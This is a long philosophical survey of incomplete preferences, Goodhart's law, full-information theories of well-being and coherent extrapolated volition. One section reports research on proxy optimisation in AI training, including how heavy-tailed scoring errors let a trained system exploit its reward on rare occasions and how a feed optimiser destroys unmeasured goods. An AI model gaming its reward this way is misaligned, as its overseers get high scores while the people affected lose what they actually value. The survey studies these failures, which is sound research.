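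Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) report in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that gaps in people's preferences are everywhere in ordinary life, although orthodox decision theory offers no advice to people who have them. We can describe such a person with several rankings of the same options, perhaps one that gives more weight to security and another that gives more weight to music. She prefers one option to another only if it is higher on every ranking. She can then rule out any option when she prefers an alternative, but several options will often remain, and being consistent doesn't require her to pick one ranking and discard the others.

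### When measures that agree come apart

Having several rankings is harmless as long as they lead to the same choices. Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) explains why they may stop doing so, building on an observation by a LessWrong commenter called Thrasymachus. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip. On a graph of the two strengths, the points form a tilted ellipse whose rightmost point isn't its highest.

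Suppose arm strength and grip strength are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, each measured in standard deviations from the average. Someone with arm strength *x* has an expected grip of 0.9*x*. That is 1.8 for a person at 2, a shortfall of 0.2, and 4.5 for a person at 5, a shortfall of 0.5. In a group of a thousand, the person with the strongest arms will be at about 3.2 on average, with an expected grip of about 2.9, while the best grip in the group will also be at about 3.2 on average. Choosing by arm strength therefore usually misses the person with the best grip, but it still finds someone with an excellent grip, and expected grip keeps rising with arm strength even at the extremes.

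The split is larger for happiness. Alexander reports that Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people are asked about positive emotion, and African countries when they are asked how meaningful life is. People learn the word "happy" from easy cases, such as a rich man with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain, and every measure gives the same result for those. Two people could therefore learn slightly different concepts and not notice until they had to compare Finland with Costa Rica.

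Alexander thinks moral views behave the same way. A utilitarian who wants as much pleasure as possible, a religious believer and someone who lives by strict rules all approve of giving to the poor and disapprove of stealing from them. If they took their views to the limit, the utilitarian might recommend filling the universe with drugged rats, and the believer might recommend an eternity of hymns. He compares these views to train lines in San Francisco that share a track for several stations and then run to opposite ends of the bay.

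He recognises that the comparison with grip strength fails here. The person with the strongest arms still has a very good grip, but the believer would find a universe of drugged rats abominable rather than second best. So a high correlation in ordinary cases does not explain the moral examples, which depend on views that happen to agree over a limited range and have little in common outside it.

Technology makes that range easier to leave. A reader of the essay said that Jesuits and Confucians could once meet in China and more or less agree about what a prudent man was like, partly because neither side could do anything that would expose their differences. Alexander thinks the extremes are a problem only for people who, like him, believe morality depends on what people mean by it; if moral facts exist independently, we should follow the correct line. Another reader said he was certain that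 both a painless end to all sentient life and a universe full of meaningless sentient beings would be evil. If he is right, at least some judgements remain firm at the extremes, where the simple theories fail.

### What it takes for a measure to collapse

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something valued, as an exam mark is for learning. Goodhart's law, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, states that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". An imperfect correlation alone is not enough to cause this, as the example of grip strength shows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that much depends on how often the measure is extremely inaccurate.

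Suppose Ruth chooses a viola teacher by online ratings, and each rating is the teacher's true quality plus an error. True quality follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the errors follow the same distribution, teachers rated at least 3 have an average true quality of about 1.8, and those rated at least 10 have an average of about 5.1. Ruth would be right to hope for a teacher rated at least 10, though she would almost never find one.

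Now suppose that some teachers buy ratings, so that the error exceeds any number *x* above 1 with probability 1/*x*². One error in a hundred is larger than 10, while true quality almost never gets that high. Average true quality is about 0.84 among teachers rated at least 3 and about 0.21 among those rated at least 10. Among those rated at least 100, it is 0.02, so Ruth would do about as well choosing a teacher at random.

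Statisticians call a distribution like this one heavy-tailed because extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Kwa and colleagues prove that, as the bar rises, the average true value of the options above it falls back to that of a random pick if the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense and true value has a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail. If the error has a light enough tail and true value has no ceiling, the average rises without limit. Both of their results assume that error and value are independent, which they admit is probably false in practice. Bad teachers, for example, have more reason to buy ratings.

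They were mainly interested in AI training, where developers often penalise a system for departing from its original behaviour. This penalty may not help if the errors are heavy-tailed, because the system can behave as before almost all the time and get an enormous score on rare occasions. That result does not require independence. The scoring models they tested seemed to have light tails, which suggests, but does not prove, that the errors do too.

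An accurate measure can also fail because it leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of these four values, and because attention is limited, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and content diversity take more effort and money to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers have the software maximise revenue and engagement quality.

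Say the feed starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, which gives a utility of 16. As the software shifts attention towards what it measures, all four reach 5 and utility rises to 20, the highest possible. The software keeps shifting attention, and utility falls back to 16 when revenue and engagement reach 7 and the other two drop to 1. At the end, revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each, the other two are at zero, and utility is 14.1. The measured score went up throughout, so the designers could not have used it to tell when to stop.

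The loss is limited here because this version does not let diversity and well-being fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility can fall below any given level if the omitted good can fall far enough. Their theorem assumes that people always want more of every good, that the goods compete for a shared resource, and that the software pursues one fixed measure as far as it can. It also assumes that, within the resource limit, no amount of one good can make up for endless losses of another. Where goods support each other, as friendship and music might in an orchestra, pursuing one may not harm the other until Ruth has no spare evenings left.

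A measure can also include too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that rewarding a means even slightly as if it were an end can produce severe failure. Suppose a concert is worth 100 to Ruth and takes 40 weeks to prepare, an average of 2.5 a week. She then comes to enjoy shopping for bows instead of practising, which is worth 5 a week to her. A concert is still worth twenty times as much as a week of shopping, but if she maximises her weekly average, she will never give another concert. People who adopt an institution's score can go wrong in a similar way, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture.

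### Stopping short of the maximum

If the damage comes from pushing preferences too far, people could accept an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best, which the economist Herbert Simon called "satisficing." The example of bought ratings shows how this can help. If Ruth set no minimum rating, her teacher's quality would average 0. The average is highest, at about 0.85, when she sets the minimum a little below 3, and it falls as she raises the minimum further.

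If the ratings were accurate, however, the same bar would make her miss the better teachers above it. So she has to know something about the errors in the ratings before she can decide what counts as good enough. A satisficer with very high standards is no safer than a maximiser, because Kwa and colleagues' theorem about raising the bar applies to someone who picks at random from whatever clears it.

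One of Alexander's readers suggested keeping several rankings, scaling them so that they roughly agree about ordinary life, and choosing the option whose lowest score is highest. Suppose Ruth's present life scores 5 for pleasure and 5 for achievement. A perfect drug would score 100 for pleasure and −50 for achievement, and a shorter working week would score 7 and 6. The rule selects the shorter week. It can never leave her below 5 on either ranking, because she can always keep the life she has. But it would also choose the shorter week over a life that scored 100 for pleasure and 5.9 for achievement. The rule also needs a common scale for pleasure and achievement, which people who believe in incommensurable goods say we lack.

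Another reader wanted to avoid extreme cases by steering the world towards conditions in which familiar moral views agree. That protects people from terrible mistakes, but it would also rule out any great improvement that seemed strange to them at the start. For example, people applying this rule in the sixteenth century might have had doubts about anaesthetics.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that people regularly change the measure the software optimises. In their model, this produces gains even if the software behaves as badly as the measure allows. The feed's designers could stop when all four goods reached 5, or start counting diversity once it began to run short. They could no longer set a goal once and leave it alone. They would also need to notice what was missing, and if they relied on users to tell them, a year with the feed might have changed what those users missed.

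## What a fully informed version of you would want

If a year of using a feed can change what people miss, their complaints are a poor guide to what they have lost by using it. It might be better to ask what they would want if they knew the facts. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) starts with cases in which learning new facts seems to improve what a person wants. A thirsty man no longer wants the liquid in a glass once he learns that it is poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged changes his mind when he learns that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused.

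According to full-information theories, what is good for a person is what she would want if she were fully informed, either for herself or for her actual, less informed self. Most of these theories are subjectivist, meaning that her informed desires make something good for her rather than reveal that it was already good.

### From Sidgwick to Railton

In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything he could do. This forecast had to be "emotional as well as intellectual", so that the man felt what each outcome would be like. In 1971 John Rawls applied the idea to whole plans of life. He held that a person's good is the plan she would choose if she had all the relevant facts and reflected carefully on what it would be like to carry out each plan. In 1982 the economist John Harsanyi added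 that she should reason with the greatest possible care and be in the state of mind best suited to rational choice.

Richard Brandt had turned the idea into a test in 1979. The test, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, uses only facts and logic. A person repeatedly pictures the information relevant to a desire, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Brandt considers the desire rational if it would survive this process. It doesn't matter what the desire is for, so Rawls's man who wants to count blades of grass passes if he would still want to after confronting the facts.

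But enough repetition might wear down almost any desire. Brandt answered that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure to the facts would actually diminish it. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that what "would actually" happen is still hypothetical. It is, but we readily accept other hypothetical claims, such as that a glass would break if someone dropped it. It seems harder to tell whether the facts or the repetition weakened the desire. Someone may tire of a song by the fiftieth hearing without learning anything new about it.

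Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how many conditions a fully informed person must meet. If I want a strong drug, I should know its long-term effects and the alternatives, be able to understand what I am told, and reason well about means and ends. I should also have experienced all the lives open to me, since I may not know how a life would affect me until I have lived it. A version of me who met all these conditions would be very unlike me.

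What a fully informed person wants for herself can be a poor guide to what is good for the actual person. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* gives the example of a woman who wants to go to the cinema and would benefit from looking up the times. Her fully informed self already knows the times, so she has no wish to look them up. If only the informed self's wants for herself counted, looking up the times would not count as good for the actual woman.

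Peter Railton's 1986 version avoids this problem. He asks what a person's informed self would want her actual self to want, given her actual situation. The informed self would want her to look up the times. The same change resolves Griffin's caviar example, because a man's informed self might want caviar but need not recommend it to his actual self, whose palate is untrained.

Railton's adviser therefore has a preference about someone else's preferences, or nearly someone else's, and we need to know why she has it. Shemmer compares her to John, who, for his own benefit, wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. If an adviser wanted leisure for herself and hard work for her actual self, we would suspect malice before concluding that hard work was good for that self. We could require the adviser to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting to promote a person's well-being,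 which is what the theory set out to define. Shemmer instead suggests requiring her to give only advice that the actual person could in principle reasonably accept, if necessary on the word of someone they have reason to trust. He then argues that the resulting account doesn't match what we ordinarily think of as well-being.

Some of what an informed person wants is not for her own benefit. In *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, Sobel (1998) asks whether you would rather save 10,000 acres of rain forest or get an important boost to your career. You might be fully informed about both and choose the forest, without thinking it would make your own life go better. If every informed preference counted towards a person's well-being, she could never knowingly sacrifice her own interests. So a theory of well-being has to leave out some informed preferences, and Sobel finds no convincing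 account of which ones. This problem matters less for improving preferences, because a change could make someone's preferences better even if it made her life slightly worse.

### The same facts in different forms

*Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) discusses a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles. Brandt would have him ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy. Velleman objects that the same facts can be represented in different ways, with different effects on desire. The professor could learn about the climate of Los Angeles from a table of temperatures or from a film of people on a beach in January. Both might be accurate, but he might decide to move only after seeing the film.

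Even a small change of wording can affect people's judgments, as in an experiment Geurts describes in *Goodness*. The psychologist Irwin Levin asked people to rate minced beef. One group read that it was "75% lean" and another that it was "25% fat". The first group rated it higher for quality and taste, among other things. In a later study, the difference shrank after people tasted the beef but didn't disappear.

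Brandt's demand for the most vivid representation doesn't determine which representation to use. *Two Kinds of Imaginative Vividness* argues that no single notion of vividness explains both what people can learn from imagining something and why imagining it sometimes moves them. A mental image may imitate perception very accurately and still leave a person unmoved.

We could show people every representation. This should work for the beef, since anyone who sees both labels can work out that they describe the same meat. It works less well for the professor, because we would still have to decide how often to show him the film and whether to show it before or after the table.

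A better reply is that the representation should match what living through the option would be like. If the professor will spend most Januaries in an office, the film of the beach is misleading, even if all the footage is real. But this reply helps only when the person will live through the option. A donor can learn about a distant famine from a number or from a photograph of one child, and neither shows her something she will experience. Velleman's objection seems strongest for preferences like hers.

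### Knowing many lives from the inside

*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) argues that the approach is unworkable. Sobel claims that people can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. In his example, an adviser who has had many kisses can no longer find out what a particular kiss would be like as a first kiss.

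*Against Utilitarianism* reconstructs Sobel's argument and distinguishes two ways an adviser might try to learn about many lives. In the serial model, she lives them one after another and remembers them all. Suppose Ruth's adviser spends forty years as a violist and then starts again as a woman who never took up an instrument. She will still hear every tune on the radio as a violist would, so she won't learn what the second life is like for a woman who never played.

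If she lives the lives in the opposite order, she may reach a different verdict. Ten lives can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and the idea of full information gives no reason to prefer any one of them.

In the amnesia model, the adviser forgets each life before she begins the next, and gets all her memories back at the end. This keeps her memories of other lives from affecting how she experiences each one, but they can still affect how she compares them afterwards. A memory of simple religious faith may feel very different to someone who also remembers thirty lives without it. Sobel adds that the process might drive her insane. Stipulating that she stays sane may not help, because anyone who could might be too unlike Ruth to advise her.

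Sobel also points out that the informed self will change over time. A fully informed Ruth of 25 may disagree with a fully informed Ruth of 60, and choosing one of them seems arbitrary.

*Against Utilitarianism* treats the fear of madness as a mistake about what an ideal is, because an ideal judge need not have the weaknesses that would make a human being break down under the strain of full information. This answers the fear but makes another of Sobel's points, quoted in Murphy (1999), more pressing: the limitations we remove by idealising play a fundamental part in shaping our capacity to value things as we do. For example, Ruth's pleasure in finally playing a difficult passage may depend on her finding it difficult.

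Other replies deny that the adviser has to live the lives. In a 2006 thesis, Anton Tupa argued that the adviser could judge a life without adopting its point of view, because she could know facts about what it was like. This seems right for many comparisons. To borrow an example from a reader of *Against Utilitarianism*, people don't need to have been beaten up by baboons to know that a day with a good book is better. Tupa's argument is less convincing for the lives that trouble Sobel, where an adviser who knew all the facts about a life might still not know how it would seem to her.

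In another thesis from 2006, Stephen Campbell has the judge compare lives two at a time, using a points system to deal with ties and cycles. This produces a ranking that is accurate but not exact, much as people do when they decide which ice cream they like best. Another reader goes further and accepts gaps in the ranking. If some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and some another, then neither life is better for that person, just as a definition of baldness can leave some heads unclassified. The theory then no longer gives a complete ranking of lives, but people's ordinary preferences have gaps too, and people can still rule out bad options.

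If a person's good is defined as whatever the adviser would recommend, any error in the procedure makes the definition wrong. Occasional errors are acceptable if we only use the procedure to estimate what is good for someone. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* uses this distinction to defend coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to have an AI act on people's idealised preferences. It considers a parliament in which several versions of the same person, developed from different starting times and along different paths, vote and bargain with each other. No member needs amnesia, and no member of any particular age has the final say. But no member knows every life, and somebody has to choose the members. If most of the possible paths led to madness, most members of a randomly selected parliament would probably be mad.

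Living a life may also be a bad way to judge it. In a comment on the same essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines himself as a future heroin addict who thinks heroin is an excellent idea. He doesn't want the strength of that future craving to count as a reason to give him heroin now. He would rather judge the future experiences by his present values, with full knowledge of what those experiences would be. The adviser would then not have to live every life. But people could also reject a life because it conflicts with their present values, and the value of some lives may lie partly in how they change a person's values.

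### An adviser who looks down on ordinary life

An adviser who had known the best lives imaginable might decide that her limited, actual self would be better off dead. Sobel worries that she would be comparing her actual self's life with her own instead of judging it on its merits. Many of us would feel similar horror at the prospect of severe mental damage from an accident, even if we might find that life bearable once we were living it.

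Yudkowsky traces the problem to how people evaluate gains and losses. They judge outcomes relative to their current position, and a loss hurts two to two and a half times as much as an equal gain pleases. Suppose the adviser's life is worth 100, an ordinary life is worth 60 and death is worth 0. Measured from death, the ordinary life is a gain of 60. Measured from the adviser's position, it is a loss of 40, which she counts as −80 if she doubles her losses. She would then rank it below death if she still counted death as 0. But if she also measured death from her own position, she would count it as −200 and prefer the ordinary life.

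The adviser reaches her grim advice by using two starting points at once. She might defend it by saying that the dead feel no loss, but Ruth doesn't feel the loss of the adviser's life either, since Ruth never had it, and a fully informed adviser would know that. The objection is therefore stronger against an adviser with ordinary human biases than against one as rational as Railton requires. We would still need a way to remove the adviser's bias without changing what she cares about.

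Another reader suggests that the adviser would recommend raising the ordinary person to her level, which he thinks must be possible if we could create the adviser. But the adviser is imaginary, and we can describe what she would want without being able to turn anyone into her.

### Why anyone should listen to the adviser

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) starts from choices between a religious and a secular life, or between a life that develops the intellect and one that develops empathy. Each option would make the chooser a different person, with different loves and hates. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, distinguishes two arguments.

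One problem is whether a fully informed self has authority over the actual person. Suppose a tactless woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her fully informed self would need empathy she lacks to understand fully how this feels to them. That self would want her to be kinder, but she may not care what a more empathetic version of herself wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-loving self would like her to. Rosati assumes here that something can be good for a person only if it connects with what she cares about, at least under suitable conditions.

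Sarch (2010) examines five arguments that Rosati gives for such assumptions and finds that none succeeds. Beaulieu (1997) accepts more of her starting point. Rosati thinks full-information theories cannot properly address what kind of person to be, because they identify people with their current motives. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among those motives. If the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, her adviser's empathy serves something she already cares about. His reply wouldn't apply to a tactless woman who had no such wish.

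Rosati is unsure how far the objection goes. According to Shemmer, she allows that the informed self may have authority as long as it addresses the concerns that made the person look for a wider view. Ruth asks about the orchestra because she wants to spend her evenings on something worthwhile. An adviser would address that concern by telling her she would find this in rehearsals, but not by recommending beekeeping after losing all interest in music.

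Shemmer describes a harder case, in which a man's informed self goes through a religious conversion that the information permits but doesn't require. The convert wants the man to convert too. The man could reasonably refuse, because the facts alone didn't lead to the conversion. This suggests that an informed self's advice has a strong claim on a person when the facts would lead anyone with his concerns to it, and a much weaker claim when the advice reflects something else that happened while the informed self was learning them.

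Rosati also argues that no such adviser could exist. To compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of determined obtuseness, she would have to appreciate each fully, which normal people can do only if they are already a certain sort of person. Anyone who could be both sorts of person would be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own from which to prefer either life. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such a being is very hard to imagine, but not that it is impossible. Shemmer, however, thinks Rosati and Sobel have refuted Railton's view as it stands, because a person cannot occupy conflicting points of view at the same time.

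Loeb's doubts are partly practical. Acquiring the information could take lifetimes, and what a person wants might keep changing as she learned more. We could limit the information to the science of her day, but then the same life would be good for her in one century and bad in another merely because scientific knowledge had changed. *Against Utilitarianism* replies that physics allows for minds that learn much faster than ours. Perhaps it does, but a faster and larger mind is also less like the person whose preferences it is supposed to represent.

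People believe that what is good for someone must be able to motivate her, and also that she can judge it better the more she knows. But the more the adviser knows, the less reason we have to expect her conclusions to motivate the person she advises. This tension seems to be the deeper problem, and Loeb thinks no single theory can resolve it.

### Why idealise at all

The objections so far concern what the informed self would be like. David Enoch asked in 2005 why subjectivists should care about her. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) sets out Enoch's argument at length and answers it.

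Enoch compares desires to a watch. We charge a watch's battery and clean its mechanism because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever my watch read, I would have no reason to charge the battery. Subjectivists believe that desires make things good, so they seem to have no reason to improve desires with information either.

Subjectivists could answer that idealised desires give more plausible results. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. A theory based on actual desires seems to imply that marrying him would be good for her. Enoch calls it ad hoc to adjust a theory just to get the right answers, without an independent reason. People do try to imagine options more fully before they decide, but this doesn't persuade him either.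 He thinks they do it because they believe in truths about value that are independent of them, whether or not there are any. He concedes that a subjectivist could admit this, call the ordinary belief mistaken, and propose idealised desires as a replacement that keeps most of what was useful in that belief.

Sobel doubts that anyone appealed to what people would want if fully informed just to get answers they had already chosen. Critics often object that nobody can know what a fully informed person would want, so the method would be an odd choice for someone trying to rig the result.

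His own reason for idealising is simpler. A person who wants something under a false impression doesn't, in a sense, want that thing as it really is. The woman wants a happy marriage with a man who exists only in her imagination. Once she has accurate information about the real man, we can see whether she wants him. As with the watch, she can be right or wrong about an independent fact, but the fact is what the marriage would be like, not whether it would be good.

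Sobel compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester cleanses the person's palate between flavours, varies the order and makes sure that toothpaste hasn't affected the first taste. The test can be double-blind, and the tester doesn't need to know which flavour ought to win. These precautions make sense because they let the person taste what each flavour is really like.

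This seems a good answer to Enoch, but it supports idealisation only as far as an accurate forecast is possible. Sobel acknowledges this limit, and he argued in 1994 that no one could have such a forecast of every life. His reason for idealising supports becoming better informed, but does not settle whether a fully informed version of you is possible.

Alternatively, the ice-cream taster may have wanted an enjoyable flavour all along and only learned from the test how to get it. Donald Hubin builds a theory on this idea, using only people's actual desires for things for their own sake. If Ruth joined the orchestra and was disappointed, that would suggest she had never wanted to play in an orchestra for its own sake. She may have wanted company, or something to be proud of, and been wrong about where to find it. Eden Lin and Dale Dorsey have also defended the view that subjectivists need not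 idealise.

Enoch asks why only some actual desires should count on such a theory, and thinks this needs a justification just as idealisation does. Sobel takes this to show that Enoch's default position for subjectivists would count every actual desire, even those a person disowns, on the grounds that this connects her good with who she is. But people often feel closer to the desires they would have if they knew more than to some of those they have now. Travellers ask local people where to eat, and the desires they form on hearing the answer don't feel alien to them.

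*Well-Being and the Priority of Values* (Raibley, 2010) quotes in full an example from Derek Parfit that is a serious problem for theories based on actual desires. Parfit offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which you can always satisfy because he will give you plenty of the drug. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful in itself. If satisfying strong desires makes a life go better, you should accept, even if you would rather not be addicted.

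Hubin's restriction may not help here, since you might want the injection for its own sake. Full information may not help either, because you could know everything about the drug and still crave it in the morning. Railton's adviser can deal with the case more easily, because she doesn't have the craving and can want you not to have it. Whatever its other defects, his theory allows that a desire can be fully informed and still not worth acquiring, which matters to anyone who plans to change what people want.

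Raibley would rely instead on people's values, the concerns they organize their lives around. A diner may briefly want ketchup more intensely than anything else, but getting it does little for what she cares about. Raibley can reject Parfit's offer without appealing to an informed self, if we can tell a person's values from her other desires.

### Better information without full information

Many subjectivists do not require full information. Bernard Williams required only that a person be free of false beliefs. David Lewis required accurate powers of imagination, but not knowledge of every truth. Even Rosati refers to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone isn't distressed and knows the information available to her. Norlin concludes that Rosati's arguments do not affect theories with more modest conditions, and Murphy suggests something similar about Sobel's.

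This seems right about the problem of knowing many lives. The thirsty man doesn't need amnesia, or to live as anyone else, to learn that his glass contains poison, and learning it won't make him look down on his former self. Rosati's worry about authority remains, but it is weaker, because the man has learned one fact and kept all his concerns.

Velleman's objection applies to small amounts of information as much as to large ones. Anyone who tells Ruth about the orchestra has to choose how to tell her, and that choice can influence what she wants. Enoch's objection also applies to both. If subjectivists had no reason to give a person all the facts, they would have no reason to correct a single false belief. But Sobel's answer works on a small scale too, since one correction can be enough to show that someone wanted a thing that didn't exist.

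If we give up full information as a standard, we can't assume that a better-informed preference is a better one. Suppose Ruth learns that the rehearsal hall is cold and decides to stay at home. She then learns that the players go to the pub afterwards and decides to go, but changes her mind again when she hears that they make fun of the violas. She knows more at each step, but her preference keeps reversing. If there were a fact about what she would want with full information, we could judge which of her preferences came closest to it.

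We can instead ask whether the old preference depended on a mistake that the new fact corrected. The thirsty man still wants water, but now he knows there is none in the glass. That is clearly an improvement, and it doesn't require an ideal adviser. Ruth could correct her guesses about Tuesday evenings in the same way, by playing with the orchestra for a trial term. But she couldn't learn from it what it would be like to have played for twenty years, because by then her tastes, friends and ambitions might all have changed. Even if she came to love that life, she wouldn't necessarily have been mistaken to prefer her present one.

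## How far reflection on values can be carried

Ruth's trial term would take a few months and leave her much the same person. She could go further by reading about other lives, arguing with friends, working on the traits she dislikes in herself, and thinking again about the orchestra after each change. She would only need to reflect a little better each time, not know everything. But after enough small changes, it becomes unclear whether the resulting wishes still belong to the person who started.

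### A wish formed in company

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed acting on the wishes that humanity would reach through a long process of this kind. The proposal was a goal for a future AI, but much of it concerns what it means to act on anyone's behalf. In his opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B. Extrapolating a volition means working out what somebody would want after certain changes.

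Two of the changes are that people "knew more" and "thought faster". Knowing more would correct Fred's guess about the boxes. Thinking faster would help someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but would find a much simpler way if he thought for another week.

The clause "were more the people we wished we were" brings in second-order preferences. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but the real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If that hope would grow stronger over the years, and a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

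Yudkowsky includes the clause "had grown up farther together" because he wants to know what people would become in each other's company, not if they made all their decisions alone in a padded cell. People predictably talk, argue and influence each other, so a forecast that left this out would be wrong. He also wants to capture the social forces that make people nicer. Ruth would therefore judge the orchestra after years of conversation with other people who were also growing up, including some who had never cared for music.

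The company people keep can also make them worse, as Ruth's evenings with her feed suggest. Yudkowsky would let people's extrapolated wishes rule out some influences, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. Two further clauses in his proposal give people this control. The proposal extrapolates their wishes "as we wish that extrapolated", so Ruth could ask that her envy not count. It interprets the result "as we wish that interpreted", which allows the whole procedure to rewrite or replace itself. But Yudkowsky admits that somebody has to supply a first version good enough to find out what people's wishes about the procedure are.

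Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far an extrapolation of someone's wishes can be trusted. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how far it contradicts itself, as with a man who would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would need a long education before it seemed obvious, and at a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks someone helping a friend should stop at the short distance, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too fond of interfering.

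His procedure could go further, but he trusts distant selves more when they forbid something than when they recommend it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake hugely, for reasons we cannot grasp. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. This caution makes sense when holding back keeps a choice open, but it helps less when waiting also closes off an option, as it would if Ruth put off the viola until her fingers were too stiff to play.

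### When the extrapolated wishes conflict

The remaining clauses deal with disagreement. The proposal applies where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges" and where people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere". If the result depends on a decision humanity has not yet made, the procedure should keep the options open and wait. If people want different things, it weighs how strong and clear their wishes are, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Steering everyone towards a particular future also requires more agreement than avoiding one. Yudkowsky was revising these rules as he wrote, and he came to think that a first version should perhaps not insist on compromise, because people who had to compromise about everything could hardly agree to stop.

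Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, considers what to do where people don't agree. Nearly everyone might still want to stay alive after any amount of reflection but never agree on the best pizza topping. The procedure should then keep people alive and not interfere with their choice of topping. If people's extrapolated wishes seemed to agree on nothing, the most likely explanation would be a poor method of extrapolation.

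Arbital also describes someone with circular preferences among three pizza toppings. A helper could ask her to choose from all three at once, or give her the one she would enjoy most. He could let her choose and only make sure that nothing was poisonous. Or he could explain the circle and ask what she wanted him to do. If her answer depended on how he explained it, he could use one of the other methods. Any of these is better than refusing to help her because she is inconsistent. But they may lead to different toppings, and some may not lead Ruth, who has circular preferences among evenings, to the orchestra.

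Giving weight to strong wishes protects minorities. People who care deeply about animals, for instance, could prevent cruelty that nobody else would greatly miss. But it can also reward spite. Suppose people bargain over the future and agree that if the talks fail, one person drawn at random will decide everything. Most people want a heaven worth 1 to each of them. One person in a hundred sincerely wants a hell for everybody else, worth −100 to each of them. For an ordinary person, failed talks are then worth

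0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

That is slightly worse than nothing, so the majority would give up everything to get a deal. Thomas Cederborg pointed out this flaw. Yudkowsky accepted it as more than enough reason not to start from a random draw, in a note added to the Arbital page in 2023.

Yudkowsky also considers a case in which reflection makes only a fifth of people kinder, and the rest vote to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. He calls this a real possibility, but he refuses to guard against it by writing a list of rights into the first version, because he thinks at least three of any ten he wrote down would be wrong. At most, he would let a judge look at the outcome and stop the process, but not change the result.

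The judge's job would be hard, because people can recoil from an improvement. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Many would have been appalled, and he thinks even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by marriages between black and white people. With a veto, they might have blocked a change for the better. So a person's horror at where reflection leads is some evidence that the result no longer reflects her values, but it isn't decisive.

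### Choosing a way to reflect

Yudkowsky wanted a workable first version that could correct itself. Reflection has to do more if its outcome defines what is valuable for a person. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had leaned towards the view that it does, asked in 2021 which idealised version of a person this view refers to.

Carlsmith assumes that people's beliefs, wants and habits of thought are tangled together, with no separate set of values that we could leave alone while giving people more knowledge. Idealisation has to produce a set of values from this tangle. If a person's values are defined as whatever the process produces, we can't require the process to preserve them.

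A very well-informed self may also be hard to recognise. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This self shows him its ideal world, where patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines and compute something he has no concept for. It says the computation is a bit like happiness, or maybe abstract jazz, and probably isn't conscious. It adds that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculously bad mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced this self. But that doesn't tell him whether the process would show him something precious or turn him into an alien.

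More ordinary influences raise the same doubt. Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too might call it brainwashing, but after reading it she would say it had shown her a better way to live. One test might be to distrust any influence that would work whatever its content, such as a speaker who can convince people of anything. The novel passes this test because its effect depends on its content. People's love for their home towns fails it, since most would have loved a different town if they had grown up there.

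Giving a person all the facts seems the most neutral procedure we could choose without consulting her attitudes. It would prevent mistakes about how to get what she wants, but she would still have to settle the conflicts among her wants. Followers of Hume think people can't learn what to want for its own sake from ordinary knowledge, and Carlsmith infers that they can't learn it from complete knowledge either.

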